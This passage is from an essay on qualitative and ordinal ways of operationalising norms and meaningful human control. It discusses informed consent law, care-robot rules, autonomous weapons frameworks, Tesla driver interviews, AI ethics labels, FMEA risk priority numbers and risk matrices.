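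## The case for qualitative operationalisation, and how it is done

Advocates of qualitative operationalisation think that many normative requirements can be assessed with evidence that isn't numerical, and that converting these requirements into numbers adds little or does harm. For example, a driver who says she would be to blame for a crash gives a researcher evidence about human control, but not a quantity. Advocates can also point to areas of law and ethics where people have applied demanding criteria for decades without measuring how far anyone meets them.

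### Informed consent as a precedent

Before operating on a competent adult, a surgeon normally needs the patient's informed consent. Bioethicists usually break this requirement down into several conditions: the patient must be capable of deciding, must have received and understood the relevant information, and must agree voluntarily. Each condition is necessary, so meeting one does not make up for failing another. A patient who understood the whole form but signed it because her husband threatened her has not consented, and a hospital can conclude this without weighing her understanding against her fear.

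Judges have declined to set a numerical threshold for the risks doctors must disclose. In the Scottish case Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board, an obstetrician had not told a diabetic woman about a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth, because serious injury to the baby was much less likely than that. The UK Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that doctors must disclose any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably care about, and that percentages alone cannot settle which risks these are. In Rogers v Whitaker (1992), Australia's High Court had held a surgeon liable for not mentioning a risk of about 1 in 14,000 to a patient's only good eye. She had repeatedly shown how worried she was about that eye.

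Advocates of numerical thresholds can reply that these words became usable only because courts applied them for decades. Two doctors may still disagree about whether a patient would care about some risk, whereas a duty to disclose every risk above 1% would settle the matter. But under that rule the Australian surgeon would have done nothing wrong. A fixed percentage makes the duty more predictable by leaving out what the danger is and who faces it. Informed consent shows that people can apply a criterion, and punish breaches of it, without a number, though whether they apply it consistently is an empirical question.

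### Rules that a robot can follow

A robot cannot ask a judge what is reasonable, so its rules have to be much more explicit. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes how to turn norms into rules of the form "when this happens, do that, unless…" and then check by computer whether a robot's design obeys them. Its example is a care robot that helps a user with mild cognitive and physical impairments to cook pasta, and calls for help if the user falls.

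The developers look for something the robot can detect that will stand for a given principle. For autonomy they chose assent, which the robot can check by speech recognition. The resulting rule requires the robot to call emergency support within four minutes when a person is on the floor, unless the person does not assent, in which case it must not call for four minutes. The rule includes a measure of time, but not of how much autonomy the user has or how badly an unwanted call would infringe it.

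Because the rule has an exact logical form, software can search for situations in which it goes wrong. One search found that the rule leaves an unconscious person without help. Someone who cannot answer has not assented, so the robot must not call. Calinescu and colleagues added the condition that the user is responsive, so the robot now also needs to be able to ask "Are you okay?" and detect whether anyone answers.

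| What the robot finds | Original rule | Revised rule |
|---|---|---|
| The user agrees to a call | Call within 4 minutes | Call within 4 minutes |
| The user responds but does not agree | No call for 4 minutes | No call for 1 minute |
| The user does not respond | No call for 4 minutes | Call within 4 minutes |

The change from four minutes to one resolves a clash with another rule, which requires the robot to call for help within two minutes of a smoke alarm. Suppose the user falls and declines a call, and the alarm sounds half a minute later. The robot must then call within two and a half minutes of the fall, but the original rule forbids a call for the first four. (The article gives the original ban as three minutes in one place and four in another, but the rules clash either way.) The shorter ban also means that a conscious user who refuses help is guaranteed only one minute without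 an unwanted call, even when there is no fire. An exception for fire would have resolved the clash while keeping the four-minute ban in other cases. Calinescu and colleagues seem to want such an exception as well, since they write that a smoke alarm takes priority once the robot is running.

The developers then compare the rules with a model of the robot's design. In the example, engineers have inadvertently made the robot put its current task first. When the user falls, the robot keeps fetching ingredients for three minutes, and another two pass before it checks for assent and calls. The software reports a violation because the robot took five minutes and the limit is four, and the engineers can correct the design before they build the robot.

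Such a proof covers the model but not the robot's perception. If the camera misses a fall, the event that triggers the rule never occurs, so the robot breaks no rule by doing nothing. Finding out whether the camera detects 80% or 99% of falls requires measurement. The rule language allows for such measurements. According to *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025), the information a rule uses can be true or false, a number, or a point on a scale.

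Some rules contain no numbers. In one example from *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026), a robot opens the curtains when the user asks. If the user is undressed, it leaves them closed and explains why, unless the user is highly distressed, in which case it opens them anyway. The rule's structure is exact, but distress comes in degrees, and somebody has to decide where "highly" begins. Fuzzy logic, which allows a statement to be partly true, is one way to represent these degrees. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) more simply treats each condition as true or false, so whoever writes the distress detector decides what counts as "highly distressed".

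### Requirements that cannot offset one another

Roff and Moyes (2016), in their briefing paper for diplomats *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, describe a person who presses a "fire" button when a computer indicates it, without any clear awareness of what is going on. They deny that this is human control in any substantive sense. A more reliable button would not change that. But if awareness and the ability to act were scored separately and added together, a reliable enough button could make up for the person's ignorance. Nayak and colleagues' scoring of cyber weapons had the same problem, since a program could pass even though the state might be unable to stop it.

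Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) give the best-known list of such requirements for AI in general in *Meaningful human control*. They started from the tracking and tracing conditions and looked for properties a designer could work on. One of their two test cases is a system that scores job applicants' video interviews by their facial expressions, word choice and tone of voice. The employer sets a passing score, and nobody receives an explanation. The table shows how such a system could lack each of the four properties.

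| Property | How a hiring system could lack it |
|---|---|
| The system has explicit moral limits and stays within them | Nobody has decided whether applicants' say over how they present themselves restricts what the software may infer |
| People and software have compatible pictures of the task and of each other | The employer and the software mean different things by "teamwork" |
| People have the ability and authority to act on their responsibility | A manager has the final say but merely signs off on the software's recommendations |
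| Each action of the software leads back to people who know they are responsible | Nobody can connect a rejection with the decisions that produced it |

On the third property, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add that nobody should have more authority than ability, or more responsibility than authority. A driver who is allowed to take over at any time but has lost track of the traffic has authority without ability.

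They consider all four properties necessary, so a system that completely lacks one is not under meaningful human control, but a system that has all four may still fall short. This fits the argument against totals, but an assessor could still measure each property and set a minimum for it. A water company similarly has to keep lead, nitrate and bacteria below separate numerical limits, and an excellent nitrate result does not make up for too much lead.

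Control can still come in degrees when it has necessary conditions. Van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass (2024), in *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence*, write that meaningful human control is not binary and can vary with the setting and with the competence of the people and machines available. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues also hold that each property comes in degrees, and that improving any of them gives people more control.

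Multiplying scores for the four properties would fit this description, for the same reason that it fits tracking and tracing. But multiplication needs a scale with a meaningful zero, and nobody has shown that "compatible pictures of the task" can be measured on one. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues leave the question of how much is enough to "a thorough qualitative and situated analysis". The lack of suitable scales supports this choice, since necessary conditions are as compatible with numbers as with words.

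### Conditions and rules for weapons

The debate about autonomous weapons has produced the longest lists of conditions. According to Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?*, Article 36's original 2013 report had three elements: the people planning an attack need adequate information, a human operator must take a positive action to start it, and someone must be accountable. Governments, campaigners and academics then wrote dozens of their own lists. In *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, Kwik (2022) collected such statements from 2013 to 2021, sorted their conditions into categories, and looked for phrases such as "is a function of" and "would require" that link one condition to another.

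The result is a chain of five elements, in the order a military commander meets them. *Awareness* is knowledge of the weapon and of where it will operate. It informs *weaponeering*, which is choosing a suitable weapon and how to set it up, and *context control*, which limits the circumstances in which the weapon operates. Awareness and context control allow *prediction* of what the weapon will do. All four support *accountability*, because a court may be unable to convict a commander who had neither the knowledge nor the intent that a war crime requires.

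An investigator can use the chain to find the earliest point at which control failed. Kwik distinguishes three failures of awareness, in which the person in control does not understand the system, trusts it too much, or does not know enough about its surroundings. These call for different remedies. Training in how the weapon works will not help someone who already understands it but cannot see the street. A single awareness score of 0.4 would not distinguish these failures, although three separate scores might.

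Kwik gave every statement equal weight and expected the competing positions to form a coherent picture "once sufficiently abstracted". But abstraction can also produce agreement by removing the subject of a dispute. Hardly anyone denies that a commander needs awareness, but governments may disagree about how much and of which details. It is also unclear whether some elements are parts of control or goals of it. One of the journal's reviewers praised Kwik for treating predictability and accountability as goals, yet the article lists both among its five parts. Calvert objects that Kwik concentrates on the operator and leaves out designers, governments and others who influence the weapon from further away.

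Amoroso and Tamburrini aim for definite verdicts. As Calvert summarises their work, a human must be able to fill three roles: a fail-safe who stops a malfunctioning weapon, someone a court can hold accountable, and a moral agent who makes the decisions that affect people's lives. No single arrangement secures all three for every weapon, so their if-then rules require different levels of human control for different weapons. For example, software may select the targets for a weapon that only defends against incoming objects, such as missiles, in a well-structured setting, provided that a human supervises the selection and can override it.

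A high level of human control applies by default, and only an international agreement can create exceptions. This rule deals with uncertainty without requiring anyone to estimate it, for example by calculating how often an image classifier will mistake a school bus for something else. A state that wants to relax control has to persuade other states that the weapon and its setting are harmless enough. Those states may well ask for error rates before they agree, so negotiations can still involve numbers even though the rule doesn't.

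### Values without a common unit

People often say that privacy and dignity cannot be quantified because such values are incommensurable. The philosopher Ruth Chang, in her introduction to *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Practical Reason* (1997), distinguished this from the stronger claim that values are incomparable. Values are incommensurable if no common unit measures them, and incomparable if no comparison between them holds at all. A fallen user's wish to be left alone and her safety have no common unit, yet most people would put her safety first if the kitchen is on fire, and her wish first if she has only slipped while reaching for a spoon. People can therefore rank such values in particular cases without a common unit.

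Chang also argued that two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they are not equally good. For example, someone may be unable to rank a career in law above or below one in philosophy, even if the law salary rises slightly. If the careers had been equally good, the rise would have made law better. A single numerical scale cannot represent this relation, because two scores must be either different or equal. If Chang is right, a designer who scores a more private robot and a safer one on the same scale may be inventing a difference or an equality that does not exist. Other philosophers think such cases show only vagueness or ignorance, in which case a range of scores might represent them well enough.

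W. B. Gallie's *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956) identified a different difficulty. People go on disputing what counts as democracy or art even when they understand each other, because these concepts are complex and express approval, and people give different weight to their parts. Gallie compared the people in such disputes to supporters of rival teams who judge by different qualities and each consider their own team the true champions. Human control may be such a concept. One person may judge it by the operator's share in each decision and another by the engineers' understanding, and both can claim to be describing real control. An official formula would settle the dispute in favour of one of them, and people who saw only the score might not notice that there had been one.

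But a published weight does not hide the choice behind it, and rules in words can conceal choices just as well. In the curtains rule, the exception for distress overrides the exception for nudity, so the order of two clauses ranks a user's distress above her modesty without anyone saying so. Whether people can see the moral choice depends on whether the developers give their reasons. However, a common scale is more demanding than a rule. Developers writing a rule have to decide only the situations it covers, while a common scale requires them to fix a rate of exchange for every combination of values, including combinations on which nobody has an opinion.

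Software can also find a conflict between values without weighing them. In an example from *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026), a patient withdraws his consent to be tracked outdoors while a system is tracking him there to monitor his vital signs. One rule requires the system to stop and another requires it to continue. A checking tool identifies the two rules and the values behind them and leaves the decision to people, whereas a weighted formula would have returned an answer despite the conflict. Calinescu and colleagues want better methods for such deliberations, including criteria for when to end them. They accept that disagreement may lead to a project being cancelled, and consider this a good outcome if the alternative is a robot that violates people's norms.

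### Finding out who has control

Before people can deliberate, someone has to find out who should take part. Calvert derived nine principles from work on weapons, cars and healthcare and built a general framework around them. Besides tracking and tracing, the principles include involving a broad range of stakeholders, setting clear roles where people and machines share control, and having a backup for when control fails.

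The framework arranges people and organisations by their distance from the technology. The user and, for some systems, a remote supervisor are closest. Designers, manufacturers and those who train users come next, followed by regulators, government and society. For each of them, a designer then asks whether and how they can influence what the system does, and whether they have the necessary knowledge and skill. The designer also asks how they could improve, through experience or deliberate changes such as training and software updates, and who can step in if they fail.

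Calvert illustrates the procedure with hospital software that proposes diagnoses. The hospital first establishes which rules on consent, liability and medical devices apply, and settles whether the doctor, the hospital or the supplier has final responsibility for a diagnosis. It then decides where people must intervene. For example, a doctor might have to approve each diagnosis before treatment starts, and the software might alert her when its confidence is low. Finally, doctors, administrators, regulators and patients' groups review the arrangement.

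Someone who follows these steps obtains a map of who can influence the system and a list of decisions to make. The map may show that nobody has the job of retraining users after an update, which a formula applied to the software alone would miss. The steps do not produce a verdict, so two hospitals could both follow them conscientiously and assign final responsibility to different people. Calvert also leaves aside how to make software respond to human reasons, which is most of what tracking requires. The hospital example only illustrates the framework, so it provides no evidence that the framework leads to better systems. A hospital that adopts the framework must also set at least one number, the confidence level below which the software alerts the doctor.

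### Risks that nobody can count

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues describe the morally relevant elements of a situation as non-quantifiable. They expect a system's moral limits to remain blurred, both for this reason and because people disagree. They want humans to judge when the system should depart from those limits. A moral risk can be hard to count for several reasons.

Some failures are too rare to observe in time. An assessor would need about three million uses without a failure to show by testing alone, at the usual 5% level, that a failure happens less than once in a million uses. Engineers instead estimate how often each component fails and combine the estimates, but the result can be badly wrong if the components fail together. A qualitative assessor cannot observe the failure either, so rarity is a reason to distrust confident conclusions from either kind of assessment.

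States of mind are hard to observe directly, but behaviour can show signs of them. To detect excessive trust in a machine, researchers can give operators wrong advice and record how often the operators follow it. The resulting number is useful, but it doesn't explain why an operator followed the advice. The reason could be trust, haste or fear of a superior, and a manager needs to know which it was to solve the problem.

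The argument is strongest for wrongs that do not depend on frequency. Many opponents of autonomous weapons think it violates human dignity for a machine to decide to kill someone, even if it selects a lawful target and hits nobody else. If they are right, every such killing is wrong, and a low error rate does not make it less wrong. Anyone could count these deaths, but only after deciding that the machine's decision makes them wrong. A prohibition expresses this objection more accurately than a rate does. People who reject the objection will still want to know whether such weapons kill fewer civilians than human soldiers do. People who accept it may also want to know, if they think dignity is not the only thing at stake.

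### Interviews with Tesla drivers

The largest qualitative study of human control over a system in everyday use is probably Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025), *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems*. They reused 99 of 103 interviews with people who drove Teslas with Autopilot or the test version of Full Self-Driving (FSD Beta). Both systems steer, accelerate and brake, but the driver has to supervise them. The other four interviews were in German, and the researchers excluded them to avoid translation errors. The interviews lasted 78 minutes on average. The interviewers had not mentioned meaningful human control, so the researchers had to find evidence about it in answers to questions about safety, trust and daily use.

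For tracking, Suryana and colleagues looked at four safety features and the expectations of two parties, the driver and Tesla. A program searched the transcripts for pairs of related words, such as "emergency" and "braking", within 20 words of each other. The researchers then coded each passage twice, once for whether the feature had behaved as Tesla's website describes and once for whether the driver had felt safe and trusted it.

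| Feature | Satisfied both Tesla and the driver | Satisfied only Tesla | Satisfied neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind spot monitoring | Showed drivers vehicles they could not see | One driver distrusted it because of where the warning symbol appears | Sunlight blinded a camera |
| Lane departure avoidance | Kept the car in lane on long trips and complicated highways | Passed too close to parked vehicles | Stayed in a lane that became a turning lane |
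| Collision warning | Warned of a car veering in from the side | Warned of a vehicle that was still far away | Gave false alarms, including after software restarts, and missed real hazards |
| Automatic emergency braking | Braked for a car that had stopped suddenly | Hesitated after braking in heavy traffic | Braked for nothing and missed debris on the road |

Over 80% of the passages about blind spot monitoring and lane departure avoidance described a feature that satisfied both parties. The share was lower for collision warning and emergency braking, even though drivers depend on these features in an emergency. No passage described a feature that malfunctioned while the driver remained content. This may be due more to the interview method than to the cars, because drivers could not report malfunctions they never noticed.

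The coding also required judgement. When a car stayed in a lane that became a turning lane, Suryana and colleagues wrote that lane departure avoidance was "still functioning as intended", but they coded the incident as a departure from Tesla's specification. They did not report using a second, independent coder, which they recommend for future studies.

For tracing, they used Tesla's own instructions. The driver must keep both hands on the wheel, stay alert, be ready to correct the car and remain responsible for it. The researchers read the answers to questions on these points line by line and grouped them into themes. They kept only themes that at least five drivers had raised, and reported how many drivers mentioned each:

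| Requirement | Themes and number of drivers |
|---|---|
| Both hands on the wheel | Uses both hands (39), uses one hand (13), depends on the driving mode (16) |
| Staying alert | Watches the surroundings (17), differs on highways (7), depends on the driving mode (26) |
| Ready to correct the car | Through the steering wheel (19), through the pedals (10), depends on the driving mode (28) |
| Remaining responsible | Agrees to keep control and responsibility (19) |

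Even this qualitative study counts mentions and uses a numerical cut-off to decide which findings to keep. The cut-off protects against reading too much into one talkative driver, but a dangerous habit reported by four drivers would not appear in the table. Suryana and colleagues discuss how some drivers admitted to putting weight on the steering wheel so that the car would register it as being held, but they give this practice no theme of its own. They did not apply the cut-off to tracking, where some of the problems, such as passing too close to parked vehicles, come from a single driver.

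The counts do not show how common each behaviour is. Although 39 drivers said they use both hands, some of the other 60 in the study may do so too, because interviewees could skip questions they felt they had already answered. The share among all Tesla drivers may also differ from 39%, because the researchers found interviewees through online Tesla groups and personal referrals, and Tesla had selected the FSD Beta users partly for their safety scores. People also tend to describe their driving favourably to someone who is recording them.

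Suryana and colleagues conclude that neither system fully satisfies the requirements of meaningful human control. They had not set a threshold in advance, and it is hard to say what result would have changed their conclusion. If 99 owners of any car each talked about it for over an hour, together they would probably recall at least one failure of every safety feature. The criteria for tracing are also doubtful, because the researchers classified keeping one's hands on the wheel as knowledge, and a driver may know the rule but ignore it. In fact, they found that drivers generally knew what Tesla required but did not always do it.

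The interviews are much better at showing where control weakens, and why. Drivers watched FSD Beta closely because they expected it to make mistakes. On highways with Autopilot, which they trusted, they looked at the scenery, rested a hand under the wheel, and jiggled it when the car alerted them. One driver had "gotten comfortable with it over time" and no longer paid full attention on familiar roads. Calvert and Mecacci's formula for the overtaking car raises the tracing score with every cyclist the car meets, but for these drivers experience could make tracing worse.

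Suryana and colleagues therefore recommend that the car require hands on the wheel more strictly on highways, where drivers relax, and suggest that it could remind them less often in town, where they are already watching. They did not test this idea, which would require recording how often drivers look away before and after the change.

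## Ratings on ordered scales as a middle position

An assessor can grade a quality even when she has no unit for measuring it. For example, she might interview the delivery company's night shift, watch them handle a stuck robot, decide that they understand the machines poorly, and record this as 2 on a scale from 0 to 5. A written verdict would rest on the same evidence, but because the grades have an order, she can also report that the staff's understanding has improved since last year or that a rival company's staff do better, and a regulator can require a grade of at least 3.

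People who favour ratings on ordered scales don't have to claim that the step from 2 to 3 is as large as the step from 3 to 4. But they need a rule for combining many ratings into one, and some popular rules make sense only if the steps are equal.

### The evaluation cascade

In *Gaps in the Control of Automated Vehicles on Roads* (2019), Simeon Calvert and colleagues proposed the "evaluation cascade", a rating for the tracing condition. A later article on realising human control by the same six researchers, Santoni de Sio and colleagues, explains it using four aspects and a six-point scale. For each aspect, the assessor scores every person involved and keeps the highest score. She then works down the list, carrying forward the lowest score so far, so the result is the lowest of the four aspect scores.

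They tried this on a car that either a human or software can drive:

| Aspect | Highest score | Score carried down |
|---|---|---|
| Exertion of operational control | 5 | 5 |
| Involvement of a human | 4 | 4 |
| Ability to understand and use the system | 2 | 2 |
| Understanding of one's own moral responsibility | 2 | 2 |

The car gets 2 out of 5, the lowest of its four scores. It would still get 2 if somebody had scored 5 on the last aspect, because a low score higher up the list limits everything below it. The order of the aspects doesn't change the result, but it helps the assessor see where the problem starts. Here, people are involved but don't understand the system well enough.

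Tracing needs only one suitable person, so three uninformed passengers in the back seat should not lower the score, as they would if the assessor averaged over everyone in the car. The assessor takes the lowest score across aspects because a system needs all of them. A driver's strong sense of responsibility, for example, does not make up for knowing nothing about what the car can do.

The rule applies them in the wrong order, though. Suppose an engineer scores 5 for understanding the car and 1 for understanding her responsibility, while the driver scores 1 and 5. If the first two aspects also score 5, the cascade takes the engineer's 5 for one aspect and the driver's 5 for the other, and the car scores 5 overall. Yet tracing requires a single person with both kinds of understanding, and neither of them has both. An assessor could fix this by first taking each person's lower score and then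 using the higher of the two results. Both lower scores are 1, so the car would score 1.

Santoni de Sio and colleagues are inconsistent about whether this result is quantitative or qualitative. They introduce the cascade as a way to give "some quantitative ground" to a purely qualitative assessment. A few pages later they present it as their qualitative approach, in contrast to Calvert and Mecacci's formula, and say that it yields a "qualitative evaluation score". Both descriptions are understandable, because the 2 is a numeral that a computer can sort and compare, but it means only "worse than 3 and better than 1".

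### Which arithmetic respects the order

Relabelling ordinal grades can reverse a ranking by averages, as it did for the two systems that three assessors rated for human control. It can't reverse a ranking by highest or lowest scores, because the grades stay in the same order. If an assessor replaces 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 with 0, 1, 2, 6, 7, 8, then scores of 5, 4, 2 and 2 become 8, 7, 2 and 2, and the lowest is still the same grade.

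This car has a higher average than a second car with four 3s under the old numerals (3.25 to 3), but a lower average under the new ones (4.75 to 6). If the cars are compared by their lowest scores instead, the second car ranks higher under both sets of numerals.

*Meaningful aggregation functions mapping ordinal scales into an ordinal scale* (Marichal and Mesiar, 2009) catalogues the mathematical results on exactly which ways of combining grades give consistent results under every such relabelling. Suppose that all the grades share one ordinal scale, the combined grade varies continuously with them, and combining identical grades returns that same grade. Then every permissible rule consists only of maximum and minimum operations. If the rule must also treat all the grades alike, it must pick out a position in the ranking, such as the lowest, the second lowest, the highest, or the median of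 an odd number of grades.

The condition that the grades share one scale is easy to overlook. Under the same assumptions, Marichal and Mesiar report that if each aspect has its own independent ordinal scale, the only permissible rule is to pick one aspect and ignore the others. Even the minimum is then arbitrary. Take two cars:

| | Understanding | Responsibility | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
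| First car | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Second car | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| First car, understanding relabelled | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Second car, understanding relabelled | 8 | 3 | 3 |

The relabelling changes 0 to 5 into 0, 1, 6, 7, 8 and 9 for understanding only, and this reverses the ranking. The cascade therefore works only if a 2 for understanding is as bad as a 2 for responsibility. Assessors can try to ensure this when they write the scales, for instance by defining 2 on every aspect as "too little to rely on without a second person present". This takes work, but it requires less than a weighted sum, because assessors only have to match levels across aspects, not decide how much of one aspect is worth giving up for another.

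### A label from A to G

The AI Ethics Impact Group, led by the German electrotechnical association VDE and the foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, wanted to rate AI products the way energy labels rate fridges. The group's *From Principles to Practice* (2020) describes a method called VCIO, for values, criteria, indicators and observables. A value such as transparency is too abstract to check, so assessors break it down into criteria for fulfilling it, and then into indicators, which are questions about the product. The observables are the possible answers, ordered from best to worst.

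One indicator records who has access to information about the data and the model. The possible answers are everyone, all people directly affected, only intermediaries such as regulators and courts, and nobody. An assessor can choose among these without measuring anything, and another assessor can see why she chose that answer. Testing whether they would choose the same answer requires a reliability study.

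As in Van de Poel's values hierarchy, people have to argue for each lower level. In one of the group's examples, people who drink from a lake and people who fish in it both want good water, but less phosphate is better for the drinkers than for the fish. They would agree on every phosphate reading but disagree about which end of the scale should get an A.

The proposed label gives separate letter grades for transparency, accountability, privacy, justice, reliability and environmental sustainability, and no overall grade. A buyer who cares most about privacy can look at that grade alone. Each grade still combines several indicators, and the group considered two ways to combine them. One is to average them like school marks, so that a B makes up for a D. The other is to set minimum requirements for each grade, so that one bad result lowers the grade however good the rest are.

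The AI Ethics Impact Group recommended minimum requirements because its indicators are necessary conditions. Checking a system for bias, for example, has no effect if the developer does nothing about the bias it finds. But a developer whose weakest indicator keeps the rating at B gains nothing by improving the others, so the group suggested adding a plus sign to reward such improvements.

Minimum requirements can also avoid the problem of independent scales. The people who write the scheme can decide, case by case, that a B for transparency requires the second-best answer on access and the third-best on documentation. They compare the answers directly, so the numerals attached to them don't matter. The group expected these decisions to take extensive negotiation.

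Whether the grades on a product's label are good enough depends on how the product is used. Software that estimates the risk of reoffending has the same grades whether a court uses it in parole hearings or a social service uses it to plan support after release. The group therefore separately sorts uses into five classes, by how much harm the system could do and how much the people affected depend on its decision. A system in class 0 needs no rating, one in class 2 might need at least a B for every value, and no AI is allowed in class 4, which includes autonomous weapons.

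### How averaging came back

VDE turned the proposal into a detailed specification two years later. In *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation*, Hauschke and Hildebrandt (2022) convert the grades A to G into scores from 0 to 6. They average the indicator scores and round the result to get a grade for each criterion, then average and round the criteria in the same way to get a grade for the value. They average the criteria because all of them "have the same significance". Equal importance is a reason to weight the criteria equally, but it does not show that the step from F to G is the same size as the step from A to B.

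They keep part of the earlier idea as "anchor" indicators. A G on a negative anchor gives the whole criterion a G, while an A on a positive anchor can secure an A for it. Any other grade on an anchor goes into the average as usual. A one-grade difference on an anchor can therefore change the criterion's grade sharply. If a criterion has a negative anchor graded F and three other indicators graded A, the average is 5/4, which rounds to B. If the anchor is graded G instead, the criterion gets a G.

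The anchors also don't affect how criteria are combined. Accountability has three criteria, one of which is responsible human oversight. Suppose a product gets a G, the lowest rating, for oversight and an A for each of the other two. Its average is (0 + 0 + 6)/3 = 2, so the label shows a C for accountability. This is a poor way to treat a criterion that the 2020 report would have considered necessary.

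The median would be worse, because it would give the same product an A even though it respects the order of the grades. An operation can therefore be mathematically permissible and still hide the fact that a buyer most needs to know. The lowest grade is the right summary here for the moral reason that good paperwork and clear liability do not make up for missing oversight. Hauschke and Hildebrandt use the lowest grade only when a product contains several models or datasets with different results on an indicator.

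A newer German standard goes back to comparing grades with minimum levels. VDE's *Verifiable AI quality* (2025) announced it in November as a voluntary standard for AI systems below the high-risk threshold. Users first decide how much protection each requirement needs in their application, then grade their system from A to D. According to the OECD's *MISSION KI*, an entry in its catalogue of AI tools, a high need for protection requires an A, and the system finally passes or fails. According to the same entry, the standard does not quantify the risk that remains after a pass.

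### Multiplying ranks

Engineers were rating failures on ordered scales long before anyone rated AI. In failure mode and effects analysis, which some auditors now apply to AI systems, a team lists the ways a product could fail. It rates each one from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood of occurrence and difficulty of detection, with 10 the worst. The team multiplies the three ratings to get a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000, and works first on the failures with the highest numbers.

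The delivery company might produce these two rows:

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot ignores the stop command and hits someone | 10 | 2 | 2 | 40 |
| Lid jams and the customer can't get the parcel out | 2 | 4 | 5 | 40 |

The method gives the same number to a possible death and a lunch stuck behind a jammed lid. If someone raises the severity of the jammed lid from 2 to 3 because the food goes cold, its number rises to 60 and it takes priority over the possible death.

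Multiplication would be correct if the ratings were amounts. The expected loss is the harm from a failure, times the probability that it occurs, times the probability that nobody catches it. But a severity rating of 10 does not mean five times the harm of a 2. As Quality Digest explains in an article on the method, multiplication assumes distances between the grades that an ordinal scale does not define.

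The ratings may even behave more like exponents. Suppose one extra point on any of the scales meant ten times as much harm or ten times the probability. The team should then add the ratings, which gives 14 for the collision and 11 for the lid, making the collision a thousand times as great a risk. Real scales are rarely so regular, and a team that doesn't know what the steps on its scales represent cannot tell whether to add or multiply.

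The range up to 1,000 also suggests more precision than the method has. Only 120 different products are possible, and many of them can result from quite different combinations of ratings. *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization in a Failure Modes Effects and Criticality Analysis* calls the technique well documented and easy to apply, but "seriously flawed" from a technical perspective.

A handbook from the car industry's American and German trade bodies keeps the three ratings, but engineers look them up together in a table instead of multiplying them. The software company Sensemore explains in its *FMEA RPN calculator* that the purpose is to stop a high severity from being "multiplied away". The table works like minimum requirements for a label. Someone has to decide in advance that a potentially fatal failure outranks a nuisance, but doesn't have to say by how much.

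### What a risk matrix can compare

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other, whose cells are usually green, yellow or red. It involves no multiplication, so it may seem to avoid the problem. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) examined how well such grids agree with the quantitative risks they are meant to represent.

The simplest matrix might split probability at 50% and loss at €500,000, with a maximum loss of €1 million. A hazard in the upper half of both scales is high, one in the lower half of both is low, and the rest are medium. The matrix then rates a 40% chance of losing €350,000 as low and a 10% chance of losing €650,000 as medium, which is the wrong order, because the expected losses are €140,000 and €65,000 respectively.

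This could happen routinely in some companies. Suppose that larger losses are less likely, and that each hazard's probability and its loss in millions of euros add up to 0.75. Every hazard that the matrix rates as medium then has a smaller expected loss than every hazard it rates as low. A manager who had to pick the larger of two such risks, one rated medium and one rated low, would do better by tossing a coin than by using the matrix. Cox called matrices worse than useless in this situation.

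Even without such a pattern, the simple matrix is guaranteed to rank two hazards correctly only when one is rated high and the other low. If the hazards fall evenly across the grid, this is true of one pair in eight. Adding more cells and colours does not necessarily help much. Talbot (2018), who defends matrices, lists among their limitations Cox's finding that they correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly selected pairs.

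Cox also asked how someone should colour a matrix if every red hazard is to have a larger expected loss than every green one. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains the answer for project managers. A red cell cannot share an edge with a green one. Expected loss increases along the edge, so a green hazard near the upper end would have a larger expected loss than a red hazard near the lower end. The lowest row of probabilities cannot contain a red cell either, because that row goes down to zero and includes hazards with practically no expected loss. A rare catastrophe therefore can't be red. Many safety managers would colour it red anyway, perhaps for good reasons, but their colours would then no longer rank hazards by expected loss.

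The AI Ethics Impact Group gives one such reason for its grid of harm and dependence. It argues that multiplying damage by probability would equate going out without an umbrella before a storm with the risk of a nuclear accident. Since the grid is not meant to represent expected loss, Cox's results don't count directly against it. But the group then needs some other argument for where to draw the lines between classes, and it leaves that decision to regulators and the people affected.

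### Ranking attention

Defenders of these methods often reply that the ratings are meant for setting priorities and should not be read as measurements. A team with a hundred possible failures and time to work on ten can use the ratings to choose. A course text, NPTEL's *Design for Reliability and Quality*, describes the risk priority number as a relative ranking for deciding where to focus improvements. Talbot says that matrices keep a workshop on track and direct managers to the biggest risks, and that the discussion they prompt can be more useful than the rating. If an engineer and a nurse give the same failure a 2 and a 9, they will probably learn something by finding out why they disagree.

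In a separate reply to critics, Talbot accepts most of their findings but argues that they test a poorly defined matrix in isolation from the information people put into it. He compares this to a laboratory study of a drug's lethal dose, which does not reflect how patients take the drug. This is a fair criticism of Cox's randomly selected pairs, because people who use a matrix know more about each hazard than which cell it is in, and they can overrule a silly result.

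The reply works less well for the risk priority number, because multiplying the ratings makes the ranking unreliable. A harmless change of numerals can put the jammed lid above the collision or below it. A team that only wants a ranking has even less reason to multiply, because it could sort by severity first and use the other two ratings to order failures of equal severity. Mistakes in the ranking also matter more when the team runs out of time before finishing the list.

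Neither side has much evidence about results. Cox found little research that rigorously tests whether risk matrices improve decisions. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues for replacing them with fully quantitative assessment, using ranges of values and probability distributions. This would avoid invalid arithmetic on ordinal ratings if someone can estimate the probabilities. A team assessing a new AI system with no record of accidents may have little basis for such estimates, and rating an accident "unlikely" could then be preferable to inventing a figure such as 3%.

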